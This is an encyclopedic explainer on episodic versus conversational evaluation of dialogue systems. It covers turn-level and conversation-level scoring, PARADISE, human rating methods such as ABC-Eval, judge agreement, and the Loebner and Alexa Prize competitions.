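# Episodic and conversational evaluation of dialogue systems

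## What makes the evaluation of a conversation episodic?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech, such as a telephone booking line, voice assistant or chatbot. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the best-known examples have been large language models, programs that learn how to continue a text from very large collections of text. Evaluating a dialogue system means finding out how well it does its job. This is harder than evaluating a calculator, which has one correct output for each input, because many replies may suit the same message, and whether a reply was good can depend on what the user says afterwards.

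Evaluators can take two broad approaches to a conversation, and the same system can look strong under one and weak under the other. Episodic evaluation splits the conversation into subtasks and grades each in isolation. Conversational evaluation judges the whole exchange, or its outcome, and allows for dependence between its parts.

### Turns, histories and scores

A turn is one message from the user and the system's reply to it. A conversation of $T$ turns is a list, $(u_1, a_1, ..., u_T, a_T)$, where $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ is the reply. The history at turn $t$, $h_t = (u_1, a_1, ..., u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, is everything said before the current message. A language model $M$ produces its reply from the history and the new message, so $a_t = M(h_t, u_t)$. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) uses the same scheme, with $p$ for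 the user's prompts and $r$ for the responses. Because the history contains the model's own earlier replies, any mistakes in them are also part of its input.

A turn-level score, $s_t$, grades one reply, while a conversation-level score, $S$, grades the whole exchange. *SKG-Eval* (2026) proposes an automatic dialogue evaluator that must produce both, with a score between 0 and 1 at every turn and a summary score for the session. The evaluator must also catch failures in which the latest reply looks acceptable alone but the sequence of replies does not. The clearest example is a reply that contradicts an earlier one.

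Evaluation can also be static or interactive. Static evaluation assesses replies to a fixed transcript. In *ComperDial* (Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues, 2024), 97 chatbots and two human workers wrote replies to 15 dialogues between people, and trained raters scored the replies. Interactive evaluation assesses a system while someone converses with it. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people answered questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, by chatting with a model. The models also answered the same 396 questions without a user, which allows a direct comparison of the two settings.

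### The definition

The definition of "episodic" used here comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They reviewed multi-turn tests, including MT-Bench, and concluded that most treat a conversation as episodic, meaning that the turns may relate to each other but an evaluator can break the conversation into subtasks and grade each one alone. In the 2026 conference version, they describe every turn in such tests as "a self-contained subtask that can be graded in isolation". They argue that this design overstates what models can do, because in their experiment scores fell by 39% on average when the same task arrived piece by piece.

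"Episodic" has two unrelated uses in neighbouring fields. Episodic memory is the memory of particular past events. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, an episode is one complete run from start to finish. Applied to dialogue, the reinforcement-learning sense is almost the opposite of the one used here, because episodic evaluation looks at the parts of a conversation. For example, *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) uses "episode" for an entire conversation between a user and a chatbot.

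### One problem, two conversations

A word problem that Laban and colleagues take from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions, illustrates the difference. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How many hours does he need to have 60? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and has 60 after 5 hours.

An episodic conversation about Jay might start with both rates and then ask three questions, one per turn. Laban and colleagues divide the problem into five pieces, and the gradual conversation below follows that division.

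| Turn | Episodic version | Right answer | Gradual version | Answer that follows from the messages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Given both rates, how many does he make in an hour? | 20 | How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight? | None |
| 2 | How many melt in an hour? | 8 | The fight is with his sister. | None |
| 3 | So how long until he has 60? | 5 hours | He makes 20 an hour. | None |
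| 4 | | | He wants 60. | 3 hours |
| 5 | | | 2 melt every 15 minutes. | 5 hours |

In the episodic version, the third question builds on the first two, since its answer is 60 divided by (20 − 8). A grader with an answer key can still mark the third reply without looking at the earlier ones, so the grades don't depend on each other.

The early messages of the gradual version are underspecified, meaning they leave out details needed for a correct answer. After turn 4, a model that replies "3 hours" has done correct arithmetic on everything the user has said. When the user then mentions the melting, the model must abandon an answer that is already in its conversation history, although the arithmetic is no harder than before. A grader who saw only the first four turns would pass "3 hours", and so would an evaluator that followed the *SKG-Eval* specification, which forbids consulting later turns.

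### Three assumptions that often travel together

Episodic evaluation rests on three assumptions, and a test can make or drop each one separately. Laban and colleagues treat the three as a single property.

The first assumption is that every turn is self-contained, meaning that the request is complete when the user makes it and the right reply does not depend on later information. Formally, the right reply at turn $t$ is $y_t = f(h_t, u_t)$ for every $t$, where $h_t$ is the history and $u_t$ is the current message. Nothing in $u_{t+1}, ..., u_T$ can change it. For example, eight is the right answer to the question about hourly melting whatever the user says next. In the gradual version, however, the answer Jay needs depends on all the messages together. A self-contained turn can still depend on earlier turns, as the request "now make it shorter" does.

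Whether a turn passes this test depends partly on what the evaluator counts as a right reply. If "I need more information" earns full marks for an incomplete request, a grader can score even a gradual conversation turn by turn. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses this approach. Its 423 conversations reveal the conditions of a task one message at a time, and a fixed rule labels each point as underspecified until the user has supplied enough information, and as answerable from then on. Deciding what counts as enough was difficult. Eight human annotators found that the lists of necessary details included items that merely confirmed what anyone would assume by default. (In Jay's case, "he starts with no snowballs" would be such an item.) A rule of this kind would also label turn 4 of the gradual snowball problem as underspecified, although only general knowledge of snow would suggest at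 that point that anything is missing.

With a supplied history, the test gives the model earlier replies from a dataset or another system in place of its own. If $b_t$ is the supplied reply at turn $t$, the model produces $a_t = M((u_1, b_1, ..., u_{t-1}, b_{t-1}), u_t)$. Suppose that in the episodic version a model forgets to convert quarter-hours and says that 2 snowballs melt in an hour. With that reply in its history, it may then divide 60 by 18 and answer 3 hours 20 minutes. If the test replaces the 2 with the correct 8, the same model may well answer 5 hours. Supplied history removes errors that would otherwise affect later turns, so evaluators can't see whether the model can recover from its own mistakes.

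The remaining assumption is that a conversation's score is the average of its grades, $S = (s_1 + ... + s_T)/T$, or some weighted sum of them. Under an average, a model that gets 20 and 8 right and the time wrong earns two thirds of the marks, even though it fails a user who wanted to know the time. An average can still be informative. When Wakaki and colleagues averaged the marks that human raters gave to single replies, the result correlated closely with the marks that raters gave to whole dialogues (0.855, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, their dialogues were static. Every chatbot answered the same human-written histories, so a poor reply could not make the next one worse.

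Laban and colleagues combine turn scores differently, by taking the maximum, so a conversation gets the score of its best answer. A model that answers "3 hours" and then "5 hours" receives full credit if one of them is correct, whereas an average would give it half. They point out that this rule favours the model in a long conversation, because it gets several attempts instead of the one allowed in a single-turn test.

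Tests that make just one of these assumptions are easy to build. If a test runs the episodic snowball conversation with the model's own replies left in place and counts only the final answer, the turns are still self-contained, but the other two assumptions no longer hold. A translation task from Laban and colleagues comes close to this. Each turn added two sentences of a German document and asked for an English version of everything so far, and the model worked from its own earlier translations. Neither of the two models tested did worse than when it received the whole document at once. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 with the whole document and 42.1 turn by turn, while GPT-4o scored 35.9 and 40.9. Laban and colleagues take this as a sign that models can handle several turns as long as each turn is its own task. The evidence is thin,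 because it comes from one task and two models from 2024, and because BLEU, as they concede, is poor at measuring how coherent a document is.

An example with only supplied history would script the replies to the first four messages of the gradual version, include "3 hours" among them, and grade only what the model says about the melting. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, uses this format. It supplies both sides of the conversation history and grades only the reply to the final message, which passes if it meets every item on a checklist. It doesn't add up scores. The model also can't answer too early, because its earlier replies, including any premature answer, are already written.

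An evaluation can add up scores without having the other two features. For example, a model can hold the gradual conversation itself while a grader marks each turn and averages the marks. *Knowing When Not to Answer* has what such an evaluation needs. It provides a label for each of 1,661 points in its conversations, keeps the model's own replies in the history, and includes a control condition that removes those replies.

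### Why people leave details out

How much this matters in practice depends on how often real requests are incomplete. If users always stated the whole problem at once, the gradual snowball conversation would matter little.

People put no more work into communication than they must, a tendency the linguist George Kingsley Zipf named the principle of least effort in 1949. Herlihy and colleagues add that people are often unable to state their goals in full, or rationally unwilling to, and rely on the other party to fill the gaps. In their formal definition, a user with a goal $\theta$ types a query $q$, and the query is underspecified when it does not determine the goal, so that $Pr(\theta | q)$ remains spread over several possibilities.

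To estimate how often users leave out necessary details, Herlihy and colleagues drew 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and had GPT-4 sort them by completeness. It classified more than 23% as lacking at least one detail without which a good answer would be difficult. One user, for example, wanted parking near 72nd Street but did not name the city. The same classifier recognised only 14% of artificial requests known to have critical omissions, which suggests that 23% is, if anything, an undercount. But those requests all asked for recommendations of films, gifts or plants, so the result may not apply to OpenAssistant.

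More recent work gives a better idea of what people leave out of their questions. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They compared the first and last version of each rephrased question. The last version added information in 176 of 203 pairs. Of those 176 questions, 45% had originally lacked limits of scope such as a period or a place, 37% the precise technical term, and 33% the user's preferences about the answer. These numbers don't measure how often people leave things out, because the sample contains only rephrased questions.

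Participants in a study by Chang and colleagues could see each exam question in full, but according to Laban and colleagues, they passed the whole question on to the model only 34% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out of a prompt does not always do harm. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models often guessed the ones the prompt left out. The guesses were inconsistent, and more likely to get worse when the developer updated the model. But writing every requirement into one prompt lowered performance, because the models struggled with long and complex instructions. So users who leave out some details are not simply being careless, and a test of only complete requests misses a large part of what they do.

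### Why evaluators like separable turns

The most obvious reason to evaluate with fixed transcripts is cost. An interactive test needs a person, or a convincing substitute, for every conversation with every system, while a fixed transcript can be reused cheaply.

Repeatability is another concern. Wakaki and colleagues object to interactive evaluation because each conversation depends on the person holding it, so no two systems face the same conditions. Recording the user's side in advance does not solve the problem if the system still writes its own replies. For example, a model might respond to Jay's opening question by asking how fast he works, but in the next recorded turn Jay says that he is fighting his sister. *Audio MultiChallenge* calls this conversation drift and avoids it by supplying the whole history, so that every model receives the same context and the grading criteria still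 fit.

The strongest argument for episodic evaluation may be that it makes failures easier to diagnose. If a model fails the question about hourly melting, the evaluator knows that it cannot convert quarter-hours. If it gives the wrong time at the end of the gradual version, it may have miscalculated, lost track of the target of 60, or failed to abandon "3 hours". *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark for conversations among several people, grades a single predicted turn partly for this reason. Its separate measures distinguish a model that picks an implausible next speaker from one that writes incoherent or repetitive content, and from one that attributes a message to the wrong person. The same context always yields the same scores.

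Laban and colleagues accept that episodic tests allow this finer view of particular skills, but they object that the subtasks, such as answering a follow-up question or refining an earlier response, have no counterpart in single-turn benchmarks. Without that comparison, the tests can't show whether a low score reflects a harder task or the difficulty of handling several turns.

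## How did human judges score dialogue systems before ChatGPT?

Episodic evaluation is older than today's chatbots. In the 1990s, evaluators of spoken dialogue systems often wrote reference answers to a set of queries and reported the proportion of the system's responses that matched. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) objected that reference answers fit only one way of conducting the conversation, although very different conversations can accomplish the same task. It scores a whole dialogue by what it achieves and how much effort it takes from the user.

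### Success and cost in PARADISE

Walker and colleagues explain their method, PARADISE, with two telephone services for train times. A caller wants to travel from Torino to Milano, and both services mishear the departure city. Agent A asks the caller to confirm what it heard with a yes or no. Agent B instead asks what time the caller wants to leave Merano, and relies on the caller to object. Both end up offering the right train, A after 23 utterances and B after 10. An earlier comparison of the two approaches had found that the first completed more calls but took about twice as long, and it had no way to determine whether completion or speed mattered more. PARADISE uses the callers' satisfaction to decide.

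Each caller receives a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano, and talks to the system. The evaluator has already listed the details that the caller and the system must exchange, in this case the departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time. After the call, the evaluator checks the details exchanged against the scenario and measures how much effort the call took, for example by counting utterances or repairs (utterances that clear up a misunderstanding). The caller then fills in a satisfaction survey about the whole call.

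The kappa statistic measures task success, corrected for chance, as $κ = (P(A) - P(E)) / (1 - P(E))$. $P(A)$ is the proportion of details that match the scenario, and $P(E)$ is the proportion that would match by chance. In an invented set of 100 calls to each agent, A gets 79.5% of the details right and 7.9% would match by chance, so $κ = (0.795 - 0.079) / (1 - 0.079) = 0.777$. B gets 59% right, for a kappa of 0.555. Correcting for chance lets evaluators compare systems whose tasks differ in difficulty.

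The overall score is $Performance = αN(κ) - (w_1N(c_1) + ... + w_nN(c_n))$, where each $c_i$ is a cost. $N$ puts the measures on one scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights, $α$ and $w_i$, come from a linear regression that predicts the callers' satisfaction from success and costs.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with made-up results for 16 callers. The regression kept kappa (κ) and repairs but dropped the number of utterances, which was closely correlated with repairs. The resulting formula was $Performance = 0.40N(κ) - 0.78N(repairs)$. Two callers in the example got every detail right, so κ = 1 for both. The one using agent A needed 10 repairs, while the one using agent B was counted as needing half a repair because the correcting utterance also supplied new information.

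| | Caller using A | Caller using B |
|---|---|---|
| N(κ), with mean 0.747 and standard deviation 0.348 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| N(repairs), with mean 18.53 and standard deviation 12.3 | −0.69 | −1.47 |
| Performance | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Satisfaction reported, from 1 to 6 | 4 | 6 |

Averaged over all callers, A scores −0.44 and B scores 0.44, even though A's callers had the higher average kappa (0.83 against 0.66). A purely task-based measure would have ranked A above B. The data are invented, so they illustrate the arithmetic but are not evidence of what real callers prefer.

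At the level of a whole call, PARADISE makes none of the three assumptions behind episodic evaluation. A request can arrive in pieces, the system has to deal with its own mishearings, and the score is a weighted sum of properties of the entire call rather than grades for individual replies. However, kappa gives partial credit, so a call that gets three of the four details right scores well above zero even if the caller misses the train.

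Walker and colleagues also apply the formula to parts of a call, which brings it closer to episodic evaluation. In the part that corrects the departure city, A's strategy scores −0.28 and B's 0.45. The calculation reuses the weights from whole calls, so it depends on the assumption that whatever makes a call satisfying also makes each part of it satisfying, which they acknowledge needs testing. They also warn against applying the weights to other tasks without checking, and note that kappa cannot distinguish an express train from a slow one if both fit the scenario.

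Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021) write in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* that PARADISE became a common baseline for measuring task success. They point out that success is much harder to establish outside the laboratory, where nobody has assigned the caller a scenario. People change their goals during a conversation, and a caller who hangs up has not necessarily got what they wanted. In a systematic review of 122 studies, van Miltenburg, Krahmer and colleagues list satisfaction, correctness, quality and efficiency among the properties that evaluators of task-oriented systems most often measure.

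### Rating scales for chat

A chatbot that talks about films or pets has no specific task to complete, so researchers asked people to rate it, usually on a Likert scale, which runs from a low number for poor to a high one for good. Judges could rate each reply or the whole conversation, and the system's score was the average rating.

*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) reviewed 20 papers on open-domain chat, which has no set topic or task. Sixteen used static human evaluation, in which judges assessed the system's next reply to an excerpt from a conversation between people. Only two used interactive evaluation.

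The papers agreed on little else. They rated qualities under 21 different names, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Nine papers rated fluency, but on four different scales (0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10). Papers also used the names differently. In one, "consistency" meant that the reply was fluent and grammatical. "Coherence" was a turn-level score in one paper, for whether a reply was relevant to the message before it, and a conversation-level score in another, for whether a whole dialogue was free of irrelevant or illogical replies. Finch and Choi merged the overlapping definitions into eight qualities: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity and overall quality.

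*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) treats task-oriented, conversational and question-answering systems separately, since a good result means something different for each. Finch and Choi criticize earlier surveys, including this one, for concentrating on automatic metrics and examining human judging in too little detail.

Rating single replies to a fixed transcript makes all three assumptions, because the judge treats each reply as complete in itself, people wrote the history, and the final score is an average. Finch and Choi note that this setup also hides repetition, inconsistency and forgetfulness. If judges instead rate every reply in a conversation the system took part in, the history includes the system's own replies, but the other two assumptions remain. A single rating for the whole conversation avoids all three, but each judge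 must decide privately how much a bad moment should count.

A pilot study in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) shows that single-reply tests can miss problems that appear in conversation. One candidate chatbot, CEM, was built to write empathetic replies and did well at that in published tests. Students held 12 conversations with it and rated it 1.1 out of 5 on average. In one conversation, it answered almost everything with encouragement. When the student asked what it did for work, it replied that it was sure the student would do great.

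### Comparing two conversations

Likert ratings are also hard to compare across judges, because one person's 3 may be another's 4. In 2019, Li, Weston and Roller introduced ACUTE-Eval, in which judges choose between two speakers instead of using a scale. A judge reads two complete conversations side by side, each with a different system, without having taken part in either, and decides which speaker is better in a particular respect. Separate questions cover how engaging, interesting, knowledgeable and human the speakers seem. Li and colleagues tried several wordings of each question and kept those on which judges agreed most.

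A system's score is the share of comparisons it wins. If judges prefer system X to system Y in 65 of 100 pairs, X has a win rate of 65%, and a significance test shows whether luck could easily explain the result. When each system has held its own conversation, the method makes none of the three assumptions, but it provides the least information about what went wrong. A win rate depends on the opponent, and a judge who prefers one conversation to another may not be reacting to any particular reply.

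### Sensible and specific replies

Google's evaluation of its chatbot Meena went in the other direction and reduced judging to two yes-or-no questions about each reply. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana and colleagues asked judges whether a reply made sense in its context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. The second question is there because a chatbot can say "That's nice" to almost anything without being wrong. The metric is the average of the two percentages:

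$SSA = (percentage sensible + percentage specific) / 2$

A chatbot whose stock replies made sense 70% of the time but were never specific would therefore score 35%. The full version of Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best other chatbot tested.

This was the only evaluation in Finch and Choi's review to use both static and interactive judging. Only the static version supplies the conversation history. In both versions, judges assess each reply at the point where it occurs, and the score is the average of their answers. If a judge marks a contradiction as senseless, it lowers the score by the same amount as any other senseless reply, however badly it damages the rest of the conversation.

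### Labelling behaviours with ABC-Eval

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* mainly tested whether judges do better when they look for particular behaviours. In ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation), judges mark whether each reply shows a behaviour such as ignoring the user, getting a fact wrong or contradicting an earlier statement. For example, one chatbot in the pilot said that it hadn't been to church in a long time, then said in its next reply that it didn't think it had ever been to a church service.

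Finch and colleagues had 46 students hold 400 conversations of about 30 messages each with four chatbots. The students rated each conversation when they finished it. Paid judges who had not taken part then evaluated the same conversations in four ways, by rating each reply, rating each whole conversation, comparing conversations in pairs, and applying the ABC-Eval labels, which mark specific behaviours in a reply. The researchers divided the 16 labels among eight tasks so that no judge had to look for more than four behaviours at once. To qualify for a task, a judge worked through three practice conversations with feedback and had to make almost no mistakes on the last. A chatbot's score for a behaviour is the percentage of its replies that show it.

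The four chatbots contradicted common sense in about 10 to 20% of their replies and ignored the user in around 10%. Developers can act on these rates more easily than on a rating of 3.4. One chatbot, Blender-Decode, used a filter against contradictions, and the labels showed that it contradicted and repeated itself less than the two other chatbots that had learned from data. But it did poorly on other behaviours, which helps to explain why it came third of four in overall quality.

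The researchers compared the methods' sensitivity by counting how many of the six pairs of chatbots each method could distinguish at a 5% significance level. They used 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 comparisons per pair. The table shows some of the labels beside the ratings closest in meaning.

| Quality | ABC-Eval label | Pairs told apart by the label | By rating each reply | By rating whole conversations | By comparing conversations |
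|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Self-contradiction | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Informativeness | Incorrect fact | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | Lack of empathy | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Relevance | Irrelevant reply | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall quality | None | – | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Turn-level judgements rank first on most rows, and side-by-side comparison ranks last on all of them. Some of the advantage may be statistical, because thirty-two conversations contain roughly 480 replies, and a test that counts every reply as a separate observation has far more data than one that counts conversations. Replies within a conversation are not independent, so such a test would overstate how certain the differences are.

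A second analysis avoids this problem by measuring how well each measure predicts the overall quality ratings that the students gave after their own conversations. Labels for errors, including contradictions of common sense, self-contradictions and ignoring the user, were strongly related to those ratings, but labels for changing the subject or following up on the user's last message were not. Together, the ABC-Eval labels explained more of the variation in quality than the full set of questions in any of the other three methods.

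The same analysis gives the best argument for turn-level labels. When judges rated eight qualities of a whole conversation, their answers overlapped so much that most of the separate questions added little. A judge who enjoyed a conversation probably rates it higher on every quality. Finch and colleagues conclude that ratings of whole conversations are suitable for an overall impression but not for finding particular strengths and weaknesses.

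Collecting this detail takes time. Rating a whole conversation on all eight qualities took a median of 2.8 minutes. Rating every reply on the same qualities took 19.9 minutes, and applying the shortened set of labels that Finch and colleagues recommended took 15.2 minutes.

ABC-Eval makes two of the three assumptions. It judges each reply by what came before it and turns the labels into a simple percentage, but the chatbot's own replies make up the history. That is enough to expose contradictions, but the labels might not deal well with a request that arrives in pieces. In the gradual snowball conversation, a model that answers "3 hours" and corrects this to "5 hours" after the user mentions the melting has, read literally, contradicted its earlier answer. The contradiction label would then count against the model even though it gave Jay the right answer.

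### How far judges agree

If two judges disagree about a conversation, its score depends on who judged it. Researchers usually measure agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

Raw percentage agreement can be misleading when a label is rare. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, compared two sets of human labels for 1,634 replies from the ABC-Eval conversations. The judges agreed on self-contradiction for 93.1% of the replies. But the judges in each set marked only about 6% of replies as contradictory, so random labeling at that rate would have produced about 88% agreement. When one judge flagged a contradiction, the other flagged the same reply only about 44% of the time. These figures imply an alpha of roughly 0.41. The same calculation for the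 other eight labels gives values from 0.44 to 0.65, with the highest for incorrect facts.

That agreement is modest, but higher than for most ratings. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports alphas between 0.13 and 0.41 when judges from the same annotation company rated whole conversations, and between 0.10 and 0.51 when they compared two. The practice sessions may explain part of the labels' higher agreement. Dividing the work into small tasks also seems to have helped, since agreement among graduate students in the pilots rose from 0.39 to 0.50 after this change.

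Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Common Law Annotations* that even high agreement among judges does not guarantee that their annotations measure what they are meant to measure, or that another team could reproduce them.

The person who had the conversation may also judge it differently from someone who reads it afterwards. Finch and Choi took 100 conversations that users had rated in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition for universities, and one of the two, acting as an expert judge, rated them again. Agreement on overall quality was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.13 on the five-point scale and 0.22 when they reduced the scale to low and high. The expert was harsher, giving top marks to 3 conversations, while users gave them to 20. Finch and Choi took this as early evidence that outsiders cannot tell what the user thought of a conversation, but a single expert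 is a weak basis for that conclusion.

The 2023 study of evaluator groups tested the idea more thoroughly, with the students who had held the ABC-Eval conversations, other students, paid annotators and chatbot developers. Agreement between groups on individual conversations was again low, with alphas from 0.23 to 0.51 for ratings of overall quality. But when they used rating scales, all the groups except the developers found similar differences between the chatbots, because much of the disagreement about single conversations averages out. Results from side-by-side comparisons varied more between groups. The three developers saw larger gaps between the chatbots than the other groups did. Despite the small number of developers, Finch and colleagues advise against using them to find out what ordinary users would think.

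## What did the Loebner Prize, the Alexa Prize and other competitions measure?

Prize competitions test dialogue systems in live conversation to choose a winner. In the two best-known, the Loebner Prize and the Alexa Prize, people judged whole conversations, but by very different criteria. Loebner judges tried to work out which of two hidden partners was a program, while Alexa Prize users knew they were talking to a program and said how they felt about talking to it again.

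### Telling programs from people

Hugh Loebner launched his prize in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, and the first contest took place in 1991. The contest followed the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanged typed messages with a program and a person at the same time, then decided which was which. Each year the most human-like program won a few thousand dollars. Nobody ever won the two larger prizes Loebner offered, which were $25,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a person and $100,000 for the first that also passed a test with images and sound.

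The judge's verdict covers the whole exchange, so the format does not rely on any of the three assumptions behind episodic evaluation. A judge can reveal a request bit by bit, return to something the program said earlier, or ask it to explain a contradiction. How much of this happens depends on the judge and the time available. In 2008 each judge had five minutes to talk to two hidden partners at once, while from 2010 judges had 25 minutes. The 2008 winner, Elbot, convinced 3 of the 12 judges that it was the human.

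Fang (2019), in *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, describes an older, static version of the test, in which psychiatrists read interview transcripts but could not ask questions themselves. They could not distinguish interviews with PARRY, a program from the years after 1966 that imitated a person with paranoia, from interviews with real patients.

Critics objected to the Loebner Prize from early on. Until 1995 each contestant chose a single topic, and the first winner's was "whimsical conversation", in which an irrelevant reply can pass for a joke. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that rules like these rewarded tricks. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called the contest a publicity stunt and offered a prize to anyone who could stop it.

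The organisers held the last contest in the traditional format in 2018. The following year they dropped the human competitors, and members of the public spent four days chatting with 17 programs that they knew to be programs. By 2020 the prize had ended.

Language models have since passed a controlled version of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then picked which one was human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human-like persona, participants picked it 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They picked Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. They picked GPT-4o, which had no persona, only 21% of the time, about as often as ELIZA (23%), a 1966 program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. GPT-4o can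 do far more than ELIZA, so its result suggests that the test mainly measures how well a system imitates a person.

### How the Alexa Prize worked

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize in September 2016. University teams built "socialbots", chatbots that talk about popular topics and the news through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, give three reasons for not using a Turing test: a good conversational partner need not answer as a person would, a bot can sound human by saying very little, and a judge trying to expose a bot is not judging whether it is pleasant to talk to.

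*Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the first Alexa Prize competition worked. A user said "Alexa, let's chat", and Alexa played a short introduction before connecting the user to one of 15 bots at random. The bots did not reveal which university had built them, so users could not favour one. The conversation continued until the user said "stop". Alexa then asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", requested a rating from one to five stars, and invited comments. So many people answered with fractions such as "three and a half" that Amazon adapted the system to accept them.

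This design has a clear advantage over the studies in which outsiders read transcripts, because the person who had the conversation also rates it. Like any single rating of a live conversation, it relies on none of the three assumptions.

Users' ratings decided two of the three Alexa Prize finalists in 2017. Amazon chose the third using ratings from more than a thousand of its employees, measures computed from the conversations, and a review of the teams' technical papers. The employees' average rating was 20% lower than the public's, but they ranked the bots in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.93.

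In the Alexa Prize finals, a person chosen by Amazon talked to a finalist's bot while three judges listened. The speaker had instructions to keep going, and the conversation ended when two of the judges had pressed a stop button. Each judge then gave a rating from 1 to 5. In 2017, three speakers each held two conversations with every finalist.

Amazon's target was a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation with an average rating of at least 4.0. The table compares this target with results from the finals and from ordinary users. The 2017 and 2018 figures come from Fang, from Ram and colleagues, and from *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018). The 2021 figures are for Athena, a finalist from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and come from *Athena 2.0* (Juraska, Bowden and colleagues, 2021).

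| | Average rating | Duration (minutes and seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 4.0 | 20:00 |
| 2017 finals, winner (Sounding Board) | 3.17 | 10:22 on average |
| 2017 public, three finalists | 3.45 shortly before the finals | 1:53 median over the competition |
| 2018 finals, winner (Gunrock) | 3.1 | 9:59 on average |
| 2018 public, all bots | 3.61 | 2:18 median |
| 2021 public, Athena during the finals stage | 3.71 | About 2 minutes median |

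Neither winner came close to the target, and no team had met it by 2023, when Amazon held the fifth and last socialbot competition.

In the finals, the length of a conversation shows how long the judges were willing to listen to someone who had been told to continue. The public figures come from ordinary users, who could leave whenever they liked. Half of them left within about two minutes, but the longest tenth of conversations with the 2017 finalists lasted more than eight minutes.

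Finals scores are also a poor guide to progress between years, because the judges changed. The winning score fell slightly from 2017 to 2018, but when Amazon sent a small share of its 2018 users to the 2017 winner, with its content updated, they rated it below all three new finalists. Khatri and colleagues used this comparison because users' expectations might have changed as the bots improved. It also helps account for changes in Amazon's speech recognition, which made about 30% fewer word errors in 2018 than at the end of the first competition. More accurate recognition will probably raise a bot's ratings even if its replies are no cleverer.

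### What went with a high rating

Amazon's researchers looked for measures that could explain or replace star ratings, which can show that something went wrong but not what. Venkatesh and colleagues compared several measures with each bot's average rating. One of the most closely correlated was the response error rate, the share of replies that trained annotators marked as incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate (−0.88). Bots with fewer errors tended to get higher ratings. The median duration of a bot's conversations also correlated strongly with its rating (0.81), as did the average number of consecutive turns on one subject area (0.73). The range of topics in a bot's vocabulary had almost no relation to its rating (0.07).

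The response error rate is an average of grades for single replies. At least for comparing bots, then, averaging these grades ranked them in much the same order as asking users about whole conversations. But the annotators graded replies from real conversations, in which each bot had to deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes.

Venkatesh and colleagues also combined their measures into a single score, which had a correlation of 0.66 with users' ratings. They present this as evidence that the score can stand in for the ratings, but the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because two of the ten measures in their sample scorecard are themselves averages of user ratings. A bot earns one point for each measure on which it is statistically level with the leaders. Even though it included user ratings, the combined score predicted ratings less well than the error rate did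 alone. Two likely reasons are that it gives equal weight to measures such as vocabulary that have little to do with what users want, and that it ignores how far the other bots are behind the leaders.

All these figures compare bots with one another, and Fang warns that correlations for individual conversations are much lower. This is because individual ratings vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 on the five-point scale, so one user might give two stars to a conversation that another would give five. Averaging removes most of this variation. With 10,000 ratings, the standard error of a bot's average is $1.5 / \sqrt{10,000} = 0.015$ stars.

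Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model on about 60,000 conversations to predict the rating of each one. It used the user's words, the bot's words, the overlap between the two, the number of turns, the duration and the bot's response time. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.352 with the actual ratings, so it accounted for roughly 12% of the variation.

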